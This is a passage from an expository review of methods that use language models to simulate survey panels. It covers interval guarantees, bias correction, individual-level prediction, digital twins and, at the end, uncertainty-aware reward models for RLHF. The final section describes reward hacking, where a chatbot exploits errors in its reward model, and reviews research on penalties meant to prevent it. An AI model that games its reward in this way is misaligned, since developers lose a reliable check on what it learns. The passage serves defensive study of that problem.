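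They chose the sample size on 60% of the questions, checked the intervals on the rest, and repeated this for 100 random splits. The estimated miss rates were close to or below the target. GPT-4o was worth the most on the opinion questions, at about 58 people, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the mathematics questions, all eight models were worth about 20 people or fewer. None of these models is current, but the newer ones in this group were not consistently better. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest, came third on the opinion questions.

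The random splits made the assumption about new questions true by design. Huang and colleagues had also selected opinion questions that were similar to each other. The experiment therefore confirms the theory but doesn't show how well the intervals would work on a new topic.

The figure of 58 people also depends on the formula for the interval. The experiments used a more cautious formula than the one in step 2 because it remains valid for small samples. With 116 simulated answers and C = 2, this interval extends at least 0.36 on each side of the average, on a scale from −1 to 1, even if all the answers are identical. An ordinary 95% interval from 58 real people would extend at most 0.26. The ordinary interval is narrower at every sample size, so the same selection rule would probably have chosen a smaller sample with it, and the model would have seemed worth fewer people.

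### A band without a diagnosis

This method does separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The simulated shares estimate disagreement, and the interval around the population figure represents model uncertainty. However, the method chooses one sample size for all questions, so the width of the interval varies only with the spread of the simulated answers. Two questions with a simulated share of 50% therefore get the same interval, even if one is case A and the other is case B.

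The interval can therefore be valid on average and still fail on the questions where a warning matters most. Suppose 96 questions in 100 are like case A and 4 are like case B. If an interval around 50% contains the truth on almost all of the 96 and almost none of the 4, its coverage is still about 95%. Hou and Wang give a milder example, in which coverage is 99% on nine-tenths of the questions but only 59% on the rest.

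*Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (Lin, Wang and Iyengar, 2025) describes a simulator's errors in more detail by estimating how large they are on the median question, on the worst tenth of questions, and so on. For each old question, the method finds every opinion distribution compatible with the human answers and records the largest error that any of them would imply. A company could learn from the resulting curve that a simulator is usually accurate but occasionally very wrong, which a single average would hide. The curve doesn't identify which new questions will have the large errors. The method also requires at least two human answers per question, for the same reason that training on pairs does.

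### Estimating the bias directly

Keeping the simulated sample small allows for bias only indirectly. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) instead measures the gap between the human and simulated figures on each old question, then uses the range of these gaps to shift and widen the interval for the new question.

Suppose the simulated share was between 5 and 15 points too high on nearly all of the old questions. If 60% of 1,000 simulated respondents say yes to a new question, subtracting the gaps gives a range from 45% to 55%. Adding 3 points on each side for sampling error gives about 42% to 58%. Huang and colleagues' method has to center its interval on 60%, and in the earlier example it needed 25 points on each side. Tan and Zrnic also reverse the advice about sample size, recommending as many simulated respondents as possible, because they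 no longer need sampling error to cover the bias.

The test used a US election survey that asks people to rate their warmth toward various groups from 0 to 100. For the old questions, it used 33 averages from the previous wave of the survey. The ordinary intervals from simulated answers were far too narrow and missed the true averages, while the adjusted intervals contained them about 85% of the time, as intended.

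Both methods measure model uncertainty for a collection of similar questions. The method of Tan and Zrnic can also reduce it, but only if the errors mostly go in the same direction. If the simulator predicts 50% and the old questions are all like case B, the gaps are +40 and −40 points. The interval then runs from about 10% to 90%, which accurately reflects how uncertain the simulator's predictions are. Tan and Zrnic's guarantee requires the old and new questions to be interchangeable, so that their order carries no information. Another version of their method gives more weight to the most relevant old questions, but its guarantee is weaker if the match is imperfect.

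### Adding a few real answers

Human answers to the new question reduce model uncertainty more reliably. In *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference*, Huang and Wang (2026) combine a small human sample with simulated answers that each count for less than one person, much like the imaginary labels in Lail's method. They use old questions to find which combinations of weight and sample size keep coverage at the target.

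They tested this on 235 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 64 countries. Adding simulated answers narrowed the intervals by about 42% to 53% when each question had 10 or 30 real answers, and by 34% to 44% when it had 50. Coverage stayed above the 90% target. This guarantee, too, holds only on average over questions.

A human sample can also provide a guarantee for a single question. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls this approach statistical calibration. The researcher has the model predict the answers of many people, asks a random sample of them the real question, and calculates

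corrected average = average prediction + average of (real answer − prediction) in the sample.

If the model predicts 60% "yes" and its predictions average 10 points too high in the sample, the corrected figure is 50%. The correction reduces the error and measures how much is left. The result is valid even if the model is inaccurate, because the human answers determine the correction.

The model's predictions only help if they distinguish people who say yes from people who say no. If the model predicts the same probability for everyone, the formula returns the human average. In a worked example by Hou and Wang, fairly informative predictions make an estimate from 100 real answers as precise as one from about 148 real answers alone. They also discuss a 2026 comparison by Krsteski and colleagues, where a tuned correction improved precision as much as adding about 14% more respondents in one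 survey of people's diets. Without tuning, the corrections made the estimates less precise.

A researcher with many questions and a fixed budget must decide how many people to ask about each. To guide this choice, *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes an index of how hard it is to correct the model's errors on each question. A second model, trained on past surveys, predicts this index before anyone answers the new questions. Mistakes in the predicted index make the survey less precise but not invalid.

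The index varies from question to question, as a diagnosis should, but it seems to measure something other than model uncertainty. If the model gives everyone the same prediction, the variance of the corrected figure depends only on how much people disagree. With n respondents, it is 0.25/n in case A and 0.09/n in case B. Following the index would therefore assign more respondents to case A, although the model lacks knowledge in case B. This allocation suits a researcher who wants equally precise human estimates for every question, but not one who trusts the simulator where it is well informed and wants to ask people only about the rest.

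### Correcting the simulated answers

Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, train a small network to correct a language model's answers without changing the model. The network predicts the population's average answer to a question from the answers of 50 simulated respondents and a numerical summary of the question's text. It learns from questions with real human answers. Earlier corrections of this kind used a single simulated answer.

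Besides OpinionQA and EEDI, the study used Twin-2K-500, a survey of about 2,000 Americans. The table shows the average error on new questions as a percentage of the length of the answer scale.

| Prediction | OpinionQA | Twin-2K-500 | EEDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 GPT-4o answers, uncorrected | 15.5 | 13.7 | 20.6 |
| Network with question text only | 11.7 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| Network with text and average of the 50 | 8.9 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
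| Network with text and all 50 answers | 7.6 | 6.7 | 8.5 |

The full method cut the error by roughly half or more. The network given no simulated answers also beat the uncorrected simulation on all three datasets, so much of the gain came from learning how people usually answer such questions. Giving the network all 50 answers instead of their average helped further, which suggests that the spread of the simulated answers contains information about the bias.

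The result for Twin-2K-500 is less certain because only 21 questions were left for testing. On EEDI, the four options were numbered from 1 to 4, and the target was the average of the pupils' choices. This average has no clear meaning for mathematics questions, because option 3 is not "more" than option 2.

This correction reduces model uncertainty but does not measure it. The network outputs a single number with no interval, and in case B that number would still be 50%. A user who needs an interval could compare the corrected predictions with human answers on further questions and apply the method of Tan and Zrnic to the differences.

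### Can the simulated groups fit together?

All of these methods need human answers. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes a check that a developer can run before collecting any. If a model's average ratings of a claim's harmfulness are 2 out of 6 for men and 4 for women, its average for men and women together must lie between 2 and 4. An answer of 5 would contradict the other two, whatever people really think.

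The test used claims that fact-checkers might have to prioritize. The models rated how harmful each claim could be to specific groups, answering as a man, a woman or an average person. The weak version of the test requires only that the average person's rating lie between the other two. The strong version also requires that a single ratio of men to women explain the average person's ratings for all claims on a topic.

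Of the 96 combinations of model, topic and wording of the "average person" prompt, only 12 met the weak requirement for at least 80% of the claims, and two met it for at least 90%. Under the strong test, 19 combinations had a plausible ratio. The models' answers for the average person were often more extreme than their answers for both the man and the woman.

Some failures of the weak test may be due to chance. If a model gives men, women and the average person the same opinions, small random differences will put the average person in the middle only about one time in three. This is plausible because several newer models showed too little difference between men and women on divisive topics. But the strong test allows for such noise, and most combinations failed it too. The failures could also mean that the models don't treat "average person" as a mixture of men and women, in which case the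 separate figures for the two groups might still be usable.

A second check compares the simulated differences between groups with the expected ones. Simulated men and women should agree that a circle is round but differ on abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on human ratings of 40 claims fixed this problem, but the model then did worse on the weak consistency test than it had with ordinary prompts.

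These checks can detect faults but don't reduce model uncertainty, and a model that passes may still be badly wrong. In another example from Hou and Wang, 30% of one group and 70% of an equally large group say yes, but the simulation predicts 50% for both. Its overall figure of 50% is correct and consistent with its group predictions, but it misses the 40-point difference between the groups.

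## Predicting panelists one by one

Another design predicts each real panelist's verdict from that person's earlier answers or traits, then adds up the predicted verdicts. This estimates who disagrees with whom as well as the total.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version. It used a dataset in which 17,280 people had rated the toxicity of 107,620 social media comments from 0 to 4, with five ratings per comment. A network learned to predict each person's rating from the comment's text and the person's demographic groups and rating habits. To judge a new comment, a moderator describes a jury, such as six women and six men. The system fills the seats with matching raters, predicts their ratings and combines the predictions. It repeats this for many randomly drawn juries and returns the median jury's decision.

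Identifying the individual rater improved predictions. A standard network that predicted one rating per comment for everybody had an average error per rater of 0.90. The error fell to 0.81 when the network was given each rater's groups, and to 0.61 when it was given the rater's identity as well.

### Differences between people and doubts about each person

If p_i is the predicted probability that panelist i says yes, and p̄ is the average over the panel, the variance of a random panelist's verdict splits into two parts:

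p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of the p_i + average of p_i(1 − p_i).

The first part is the disagreement that the simulator can attribute to particular people. The second is the uncertainty in its prediction for each person, which combines model uncertainty with that person's own inconsistency. If the simulator predicts 90% for half of the panelists and 10% for the other half, the first part is 0.16 and the second is 0.09.

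A weaker simulator that cannot tell the two halves of the panel apart predicts 50% for everybody. The first part is then zero and the second is 0.25, although the panel is as divided as before. The differences between predicted panelists reflect only the disagreement the simulator can attribute to individual panelists, and the rest looks like uncertainty.

Whether that doubt counts as model uncertainty depends on the target, as in the earlier example of the two parties. A simulator may correctly model the population as two equal, fixed camps but be unable to predict who belongs to which. The 0.25 is then model uncertainty if the target is one person's answer, but disagreement if the target is the population.

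Jury learning also reports how often the outcome changes from one sampled jury to the next, which Gordon and colleagues call a direct measure of uncertainty. This rate mostly depends on how much people disagree and how large the jury is. If 60% of a large pool would call a comment toxic, about two-thirds of random 12-person juries have a "toxic" majority, compared with 98% of 101-person juries, even though the model's uncertainty is the same in both cases. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that taking the median jury protects against mistakes about a few jurors but less well against mistakes that affect most of them.

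### Sixty percent, 101 times

Suppose a simulator gives each of 101 panelists a 60% chance of saying "yes". If its uncertainty about each panelist is independent, the number of "yes" verdicts will be about 61, give or take 5, and a "yes" majority is 98% likely. But the uncertainty may all come from one thing the simulator doesn't know, such as whether a local custom permits the act being judged. If everyone's verdict follows the custom, the panel will be unanimous, and a "yes" majority is only 60% likely.

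*From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) makes the same point with two people forecasting coin tosses. One thinks each toss has a 2/3 chance of heads. The other thinks the coin always lands the same way, with a 2/3 chance that it always lands heads. They agree about any single toss, but the first gives ten tails in a row a chance of 1 in 59,049 and the second gives it 1 in 3.

The middle column of the table shows a less extreme version, similar to case B. The true "yes" share is 90% with probability 5/8 and 10% with probability 3/8, so the average is again 60%.

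| | Independent doubts | 90% or 10% say yes | All or none say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next panelist says yes | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Two panelists differ | 48% | 18% | 0% |
| Typical error of a predicted 60% share | 5 points | 39 points | 49 points |
| "Yes" majority among 101 | 98% | 62.5% | 60% |

The same forecast is right for individual verdicts in every column, so a test that scores panelists separately cannot detect shared doubt. The best single estimate for the opinion distribution is also still 60%, but its error bar depends on how much of the doubt the panelists share. The forecast of the majority changes most across the columns.

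A program that draws each panelist's verdict separately assumes the verdicts are independent, so it will report a "yes" majority in 98% of its runs whatever the cause of the doubt. To represent a shared doubt, it has to draw the unknown fact first and then the verdicts, or predict each verdict from the ones before it. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) recommends judging image classifiers by such joint predictions for the same reason. Rounding causes a different error, because a program that records each person's most likely verdict gets "yes" from all 101 panelists.

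Even a small shared part matters. If the verdicts have a correlation of ρ once the predictions are taken into account, then

variance of the panel's "yes" share = p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Only the second term shrinks as the number of panelists n grows. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.05 increases the typical error for 101 panelists from 5 points to 12 and lowers the chance of a "yes" majority from 98% to about 80%. At ρ = 0.05, the panel's total is never more accurate than a poll of 1/ρ = 20 real people, however many panelists the simulator predicts.

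The jury-learning results allow a rough estimate of ρ. For 550 comments with ten ratings each, the error in the average rating was 0.27. Independent errors of 0.61 per rater would have averaged out to about 0.19. If these comments resemble the rest, a correlation of roughly 0.1 between raters' errors explains the difference. That correlation would keep the error near 0.2 even for an unlimited jury.

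### Choosing the next question

A simulator that predicts individuals can also reduce its uncertainty about a person by asking that person questions. Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, treat model uncertainty about a person as uncertainty about the answers that person has yet to give. They reason that with unlimited answers from someone, only random variation would remain. Defining uncertainty this way avoids describing a political outlook as a fixed set of numbers.

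Let Z be the answers the researcher wants to know and h the answers so far. The value of asking question x is the expected information gain:

gain(x) = H(Z | h) − expected H(Z | h and the answer to x).

The first term is the current entropy. To compute the second, the model simulates the possible answers to x, updates its predictions for Z under each one, and averages the resulting entropies. It then selects the question with the largest gain.

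Suppose the model predicts a 50% chance that a panelist thinks a parent may secretly read a fourteen-year-old's messages. One candidate question is whether schools may search pupils' phones. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and "yes" would move the prediction to 90% and "no" to 10%, either answer reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47, a gain of 0.53 bits. A question about the panelist's favorite sport probably has a gain close to zero.

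To train the model, Wang and colleagues turned each past respondent's questions and answers into one long text, in random order. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) to predict each answer from the question and everything before it:

maximize the average of Σ log p(answer t | question t, earlier questions and answers).

The opinion experiment used 1,498 political questions from OpinionQA. The researchers held out 15% of the respondents for testing. In each of 10,000 trials, the method chose questions to ask one person from a set of 20 and predicted that person's answers to five others. After four questions, it was 60% accurate. A model trained to learn from examples, which asked the questions most similar to the five being predicted, reached 50%. The original Llama with random questions reached 41%.

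The comparison changes both the training and the way of choosing questions, so the 10-point lead doesn't measure the value of good questions alone. Enlarging the pool of questions from 10 to 25 raised accuracy only slightly, from 59.3% to 60.7%. The choice of questions mattered more for unusual opinions. On targets where fewer than 30% of the population shared the person's answer, the relative gain over random questions was five times as large as on all targets.

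Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, gave language models a growing set of each person's earlier survey answers, starting with the questions that most divided the public. The models predicted the person's other answers no better than when questions were added in random order. The entropy of a question's answers measures how much people differ on that question, which may be unrelated to how they answer the question being predicted.

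*Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to whole groups by also choosing which panelists to ask. After each round, a network that links people by their traits and answers predicts how everyone else would answer. When the method could ask a tenth of the respondents to a US election survey in each round, it was about 13% more accurate than the best alternative after four rounds. Having a language model guess each person's missing answers and treating the guesses as real did not reliably help.

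Ding and colleagues define the group's uncertainty as the sum of the individual uncertainties, so their measure cannot distinguish the columns of the table. For 101 panelists at 60%, the sum is 98 bits whether the doubts are independent or shared. If the doubts all depend on one fact, the uncertainty about the whole panel is only 0.97 bits, and a single answer would remove it. The network that spreads answers between similar people can capture some of this dependence after the answers come in, but the initial sum does not.

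### Is the remaining uncertainty irreducible?

*VISTA* (2026), a system that infers people's values from a few survey answers, stops asking questions when the largest available gain falls below a set fraction of its starting value. This is a sensible way to save the respondent's time, but the remaining uncertainty may still be reducible. Wang and colleagues point out that a small gain can mean either that the answers are noisy or that the question is unrelated to the target.

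A poor predictor can also hide uncertainty that a question could remove. Suppose the model never learned that views on searching pupils' phones are related to views on reading a child's messages. It calculates a gain of zero for the phone question and keeps its prediction at 50%, so the whole bit of uncertainty looks irreducible. A better model could have removed 0.53 bits of it with the same question.

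Wang and colleagues' other experiments show that this happens in practice. They trained models to play Twenty Questions, where the aim is to learn about a hidden object. After four questions, accuracy was 52% for a model built on GPT-2, 61% with a 1-billion-parameter Llama and 74% with the 8-billion version, so much of what the smallest model couldn't predict was predictable. In the same game, a Llama without this training that chose questions by its own estimates of information gain did almost 15% worse on hard targets than it did with random questions.

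Their theory contains the same warning. It guarantees a minimum for the model's real average log score, which is at least

simulated score − √(S × D).

S is the average squared log score in the simulation, and D measures how far the model's distribution of answers is from the true one. The guarantee is useful only if D is small, and nobody can calculate D without knowing how people really answer.

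The trained model's confidence on the opinion questions closely matched its accuracy, but uninformative predictions can also be calibrated.

A more direct test is to ask people the same question twice. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work on the Twin-2K-500 survey predicted individuals' answers with 72% accuracy. This was 88% of the rate at which people reproduced their own answers, which implies that people matched themselves about 82% of the time. So people's inconsistency cannot account for all of the model's errors.

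The ratio of 88% probably makes the model look closer to the best possible accuracy than it is. Suppose people give their settled answer to a yes/no question nine times in ten. Two answers from the same person will match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, but a model that always predicted the settled answer would be right 90% of the time. On that assumption, 72% accuracy is 80% of the maximum. Until repeated answers show how much a person varies, uncertainty about that person can be called irreducible only relative to a particular model and set of questions.

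### Digital twins of survey respondents

Companies now sell panels of "digital twins", which are language models that answer as particular people or as detailed imaginary ones. In June 2026 the polling company Verasight published four experiments with them in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026). Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in a negative answer, but it published its prompt and the error for every question in the main experiment.

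In that experiment, Morris and colleagues drew 1,000 adult citizens from US census data. Statistical models trained on about 15,000 Verasight interviews assigned each person a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote, a view of their own finances and a news source. GPT-5.4 then output the probability that each person would choose each answer to 16 questions. Because the resulting twins were composites rather than copies of known respondents, the researchers could check only totals and subgroups.

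| | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All 16 questions | 6.6 |
| Vote for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Federal budget tradeoff | 11.0 |
| Awareness of the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |
| Democrats, all questions | 13.8 |
| Republicans, all questions | 11.7 |
| Independents, all questions | 10.4 |

The Venezuela question resembles the example of one shared unknown, because the strike took place after GPT-5.4's training and every twin lacked the same fact. Increasing the number of twins from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. If the errors had been independent, ten times as many twins would have cut it to about 2. Adding current news to the prompt backfired on most questions, because the twins moved toward the national picture in the news summary and became too similar.

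The model pulled both parties toward an even split, so its errors partly cancel in the total, and the overall error is smaller than the errors for the parties. Errors about individuals can cancel too. In Verasight's first experiment, which did imitate 1,500 real respondents, GPT-4o-mini was only about 4 points off on Trump's approval, even though it misclassified about a fifth of the people who disapproved as approving.

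Peng and colleagues ran a larger academic test. They built twins of Twin-2K-500 respondents from each person's answers to over 500 questions, then asked both the people and their twins new questions. The 19 preregistered studies covered 164 outcomes, from sharing misinformation to attitudes toward hiring algorithms. They measured accuracy as one minus the average error, with error expressed as a share of the scale.

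| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The extra answers made the twins somewhat better at ranking people but hardly more accurate. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. These results support Verasight's conclusion and come from researchers who don't share its commercial interest.

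The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues count this as a distortion, and it is one if the twins stand in for a panel. Predictions of individual answers, however, should vary less than the answers themselves. With a correlation of 0.20, the best single guesses would have a fifth of the human standard deviation, and the other 96% of the variance would be uncertainty about each person. A panel made of single guesses leaves out that uncertainty and so understates disagreement. Asking each twin for probabilities, as Verasight did, preserves it.

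Kinzinger and Hartmann got much better results with 500 members of a long-running German household survey. Accuracy reached 79% and the correlation 0.59. Adding all the earlier answers to the demographics raised the correlation by 0.22 on average. But the 183 test questions were drawn at random from the same survey, and only about seven concerned attitudes, values or personality. Most were about topics such as work, housing, migration and income, which are easier than opinions to infer from other facts about someone's life.

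A twin's stated uncertainty may be inaccurate. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), a twin answered for its human only when it assigned a probability above 75% to its chosen point on a seven-point scale. Its average error on those answers was 0.97 points. If at least three-quarters of them were exactly right, the rest would have to be off by almost four points on average, so the twin was probably overconfident.

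### What real answers add

The models in these tests are no longer the strongest, but current models also share errors. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on 961 older survey questions. They call a simulator worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of r people. The best model was worth 23 respondents. If the models' errors had been unrelated, all sixteen combined would have been worth 207, but the best combination was worth 25. When the strongest model missed by more than five points, the second strongest erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

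Most of these models estimated the national shares directly, and having a model play sixteen separate people did not consistently improve the estimates. A worth of 23 corresponds to a shared correlation of about 1/23, or 0.04, in the formula for the panel's variance. For 101 predicted panelists, each 60% likely to say "yes", errors of that size would lower the chance of a "yes" majority from 98% to about 81%.

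Real answers to other questions removed more of the shared error than additional models did. On 246 questions from new weekly polls, Claude Fable 5.2 alone was worth 31 respondents. Combining it with twelve other models added 1.5 respondents. Showing it the real results of three other questions from the same poll added 7, and showing it half of the poll added 19.

For a subgroup such as young voters, the real national result helped even more, raising the model's worth from 27 to 163 members of the subgroup. A simple correction explains most of this gain. Subtracting the model's national error from its subgroup prediction removes whatever error the two predictions share. For example, if the model predicts 60% "yes" nationally and 70% for young voters, and the real national figure is 50%, the corrected figure for young voters is 60%.

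Seeing other questions from the same poll may improve a model's score partly by teaching it how that pollster's respondents differ from the public, which would not bring its predictions closer to what the public thinks. On four of the five weekly polls, giving Claude Fable 5.2 half of the same poll raised its worth from 30 to 54, but giving it recent results from other pollsters raised it only to 31. Bang and colleagues note that questions from one survey share the same sample and the pollster's usual biases.

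## Reward models that predict an average and a spread

So far, the predictions have mostly been forecasts for people to read, but they can also be used to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgments of a chatbot's answers and train a reward model to predict those judgments. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is in effect a simulated panel, because it replaces the people who would otherwise judge millions of answers.

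This training pushes the chatbot toward the answers that score highest, which are often ones the reward model has overrated. Exploiting such errors is called reward hacking. A natural defense is to lower the score when the prediction is uncertain, but the effect depends on which kind of uncertainty the developer penalizes.

### What a penalty for uncertainty does

Suppose the reward model predicts 50% approval for two answers. One is like case A, where exactly half of the population approves, and the other is like case B, where either 90% or 10% approve. The total standard deviation of a panelist's verdict is 0.5 for both answers. The standard deviation due to model uncertainty is 0 in case A and 0.4 in case B, and the standard deviation due to disagreement is 0.5 in case A and 0.3 in case B.

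| Score | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted approval | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Minus half the total | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Minus half the model uncertainty | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Minus half the disagreement | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Only the penalty for model uncertainty gives a lower score to the answer that might turn out to have 10% approval, as the developer wants. The total penalty lowers both scores equally. A penalty for disagreement favors case B because people there mostly agree, even though the reward model can't predict what they agree on.

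With approve/disapprove verdicts, the total penalty hardly changes how answers rank, because the total standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), depends only on the predicted approval p. Subtracting half of it lowers every score but never changes the order of two answers if both have predicted approval above about 5%.

On a rating scale, the penalty can change which answer ranks higher just because raters disagree about one of them. Suppose half of the raters give an answer 9 out of 10 and the other half give it 5, while everyone gives a vaguer answer 6.5. The contested answer has the higher average, 7, but its standard deviation is 2, so the penalty reduces its score to 6 and the vaguer answer wins. This happens even if the reward model predicts the ratings exactly, and it teaches the chatbot to avoid taking positions.

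The opposite error is to mistake the model's uncertainty for disagreement among people. A developer may reasonably want balanced answers on divisive questions, and so reward the chatbot for saying "people differ on this" whenever the predicted split is close to even. In case B, this teaches the chatbot to hedge on a question where nine in ten people agree.

A penalty for model uncertainty can also favor a hedged answer in case B, but only until the developer collects real verdicts. If 90% of people turn out to approve of the direct answer, its score rises to almost 0.90. A penalty for the total would keep it at 0.75 however many people the developer asked.

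### The case for discounting both

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, measures the two sources separately and then discounts for both. The score of an action is

J = μ / (1 + λ(α σ_m + β σ_h)).

Here μ is the average value that several learned estimators assign to the action, and σ_m is the standard deviation of their estimates. σ_h is the standard deviation of the annotators' ratings. λ sets the strength of the discount, while α and β divide it between σ_m and σ_h. The experiments set α and β to 0.5 each. With λ = 1, case A scores 0.40 and case B scores 0.37.

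The main reason to include the annotators is that estimators can all agree on a wrong value. Singha's test is a small grid in which a trap square gives 4 points of visible reward and the real goal gives 10, but the true objective penalizes entering the trap. After enough visits, every estimator has learned that the trap gives a high reward, so disagreement among them no longer signals a problem. If the annotators still disagree about the trap, σ_h stays high, which suggests that the visible reward has misled some of them.

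| Discount for | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.2 |
| Model uncertainty only | 4 |
| Annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Both | 0 |

Estimating both uncertainties without using them to discount the score left 13.5 visits, so the gain came from the discount.

However, the annotators were three simple programs that Singha designed to disagree at the traps. One gave steady ratings close to the true penalty, one rated the traps as mildly good, and one rated them erratically. The result shows that discounting for disagreement helps when the disagreement comes from mistakes. It doesn't show what happens when people disagree because their values differ. The agent's true return was also still negative, at −4.0 compared with −19.8 for ordinary learning.

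The formula also makes harmful actions look better as uncertainty rises, because their values are negative. An action worth −1 scores −0.67 if uncertainty makes the denominator 1.5. Singha's proof that the score falls as uncertainty rises assumes a positive value.

A developer may also want to penalize disagreement for a reason unrelated to reliability, because they prefer an answer that nobody minds to one that half of users love and the other half find offensive. More data will not settle this judgment about how to weigh people's interests. Measuring the two sources separately lets the developer make that choice openly, by setting β. With β at zero and the other settings unchanged, case A keeps its full 0.50 and case B gets 0.42.

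### How the standard model records a divided panel

Most training data for reward models consists of comparisons, in which a person sees two answers and picks the better one. The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a single score r and assumes that

probability of preferring answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

If 90% of people prefer the first answer, the gap between the scores is 2.2. At 75% it is 1.1, and at 50% it is zero.

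Suppose one answer says that a parent may secretly read a fourteen-year-old's messages and another says that this is always wrong. If half the panel strongly prefers each answer, the model gives them equal scores. It would also give equal scores to two answers that differ only by a comma, so the scores don't show that the question is divisive. The best-fitting gap between the scores is also zero in Case B, where 90% of people prefer one of the answers but the network can't predict which.

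Developers often lose even more information by training on the majority choice, which makes a 51–49 split look unanimous. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) showed that reward models trained this way predict a decisive preference even where annotators disagree. Training on the vote shares avoids this, but the Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only as a smaller gap between the scores.

The comparisons themselves are also ambiguous, whatever model a developer fits to them. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly what anonymous forced choices reveal. They describe a comparison by three quantities:

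- μ, the average preference, from −1 (everyone prefers the second answer) to 1 (everyone prefers the first);
- τ, the variance of people's settled leanings;
- α, the share of responses that would have been "neither" if the form had allowed it.

The choices determine μ and nothing else. Every combination that satisfies

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

produces the same data. An even split (μ = 0) could come from people who all answer at random (τ = 0, α = 0), from two fixed camps (τ = 1, α = 0), or from people who think the answers are tied and pick one because they have to (τ = 0, α = 1).

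Asking the same annotators again identifies τ, because

how often two people differ − how often one person differs from themselves = τ/2.

With two fixed camps, two people disagree half of the time and the same person never changes their answer, so τ is 1. Random answers and hidden ties both give a τ of zero, so telling them apart requires a "neither" option. Saravanan and colleagues proved that the two changes determine all three quantities only when used together, and confirmed this on synthetic data.

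These distinctions matter for training. A developer should average out random answers, might build personalized models for two lasting camps, and should perhaps let the chatbot abstain or ask a question where people see no clear winner. But all three quantities describe the people, so even knowing them exactly for every comparison in the training data would not show how well the reward model predicts a new comparison.

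### Giving each answer a mean and a variance

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a reward model should predict a distribution of rewards for each answer, described for example by a mean and a variance, to account for hidden differences among raters. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), they also showed that Bradley–Terry training on data from such raters amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each answer by how often it beats the others. A Borda count ignores how strongly people feel, so an answer that 60% of people slightly prefer can win even if the other 40% find it harmful.

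Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, studied the version that uses a normal distribution. The value that people place on an answer has mean r and standard deviation s, and

probability of preferring answer 1 = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and the standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.8, the denominator is 1, and 84% of people prefer the first answer.

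Comparisons alone cannot determine the means and standard deviations. Multiplying them all by the same positive number c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by c, so the predicted probability stays the same. For example, means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 6 and 8 again give 84%. Adding the same constant to every mean also leaves the probability unchanged.

The factor c still cancels if it differs from one prompt to the next, because people only compare answers to the same prompt. The fitted spreads therefore can't show which of two questions divides people more. The problem is less serious within a single prompt, where ranking the answers by the mean minus half the spread gives the same order for any c, since c scales the mean and the spread equally.

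Evenly split comparisons provide no direct information about the spread, because they imply that the two means are equal, and the formula then gives 50% whatever the spreads are. Fang and colleagues discarded these pairs because neither answer had won, so their training data leaves out the comparisons that look most like case A.

### Two quality labels

To fix the scale, Fang and colleagues add two labels for individual answers. One shows whether the answer's value is above a low threshold t₁ and the other whether it is above a higher threshold t₂, which sorts answers into bad, normal and good. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of passing the two thresholds. The inverse of Φ turns these into z₁ and z₂, and then

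s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer passes the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 1. If the answer instead passes the low threshold 98% of the time, z₁ is about 2, so the standard deviation falls to 0.5 while the mean stays at 1.

In simulations where Fang and colleagues knew the true means and spreads, the model trained on both labels recovered them better than the model trained on comparisons alone. It still did better when they randomly changed up to 40% of the labels.

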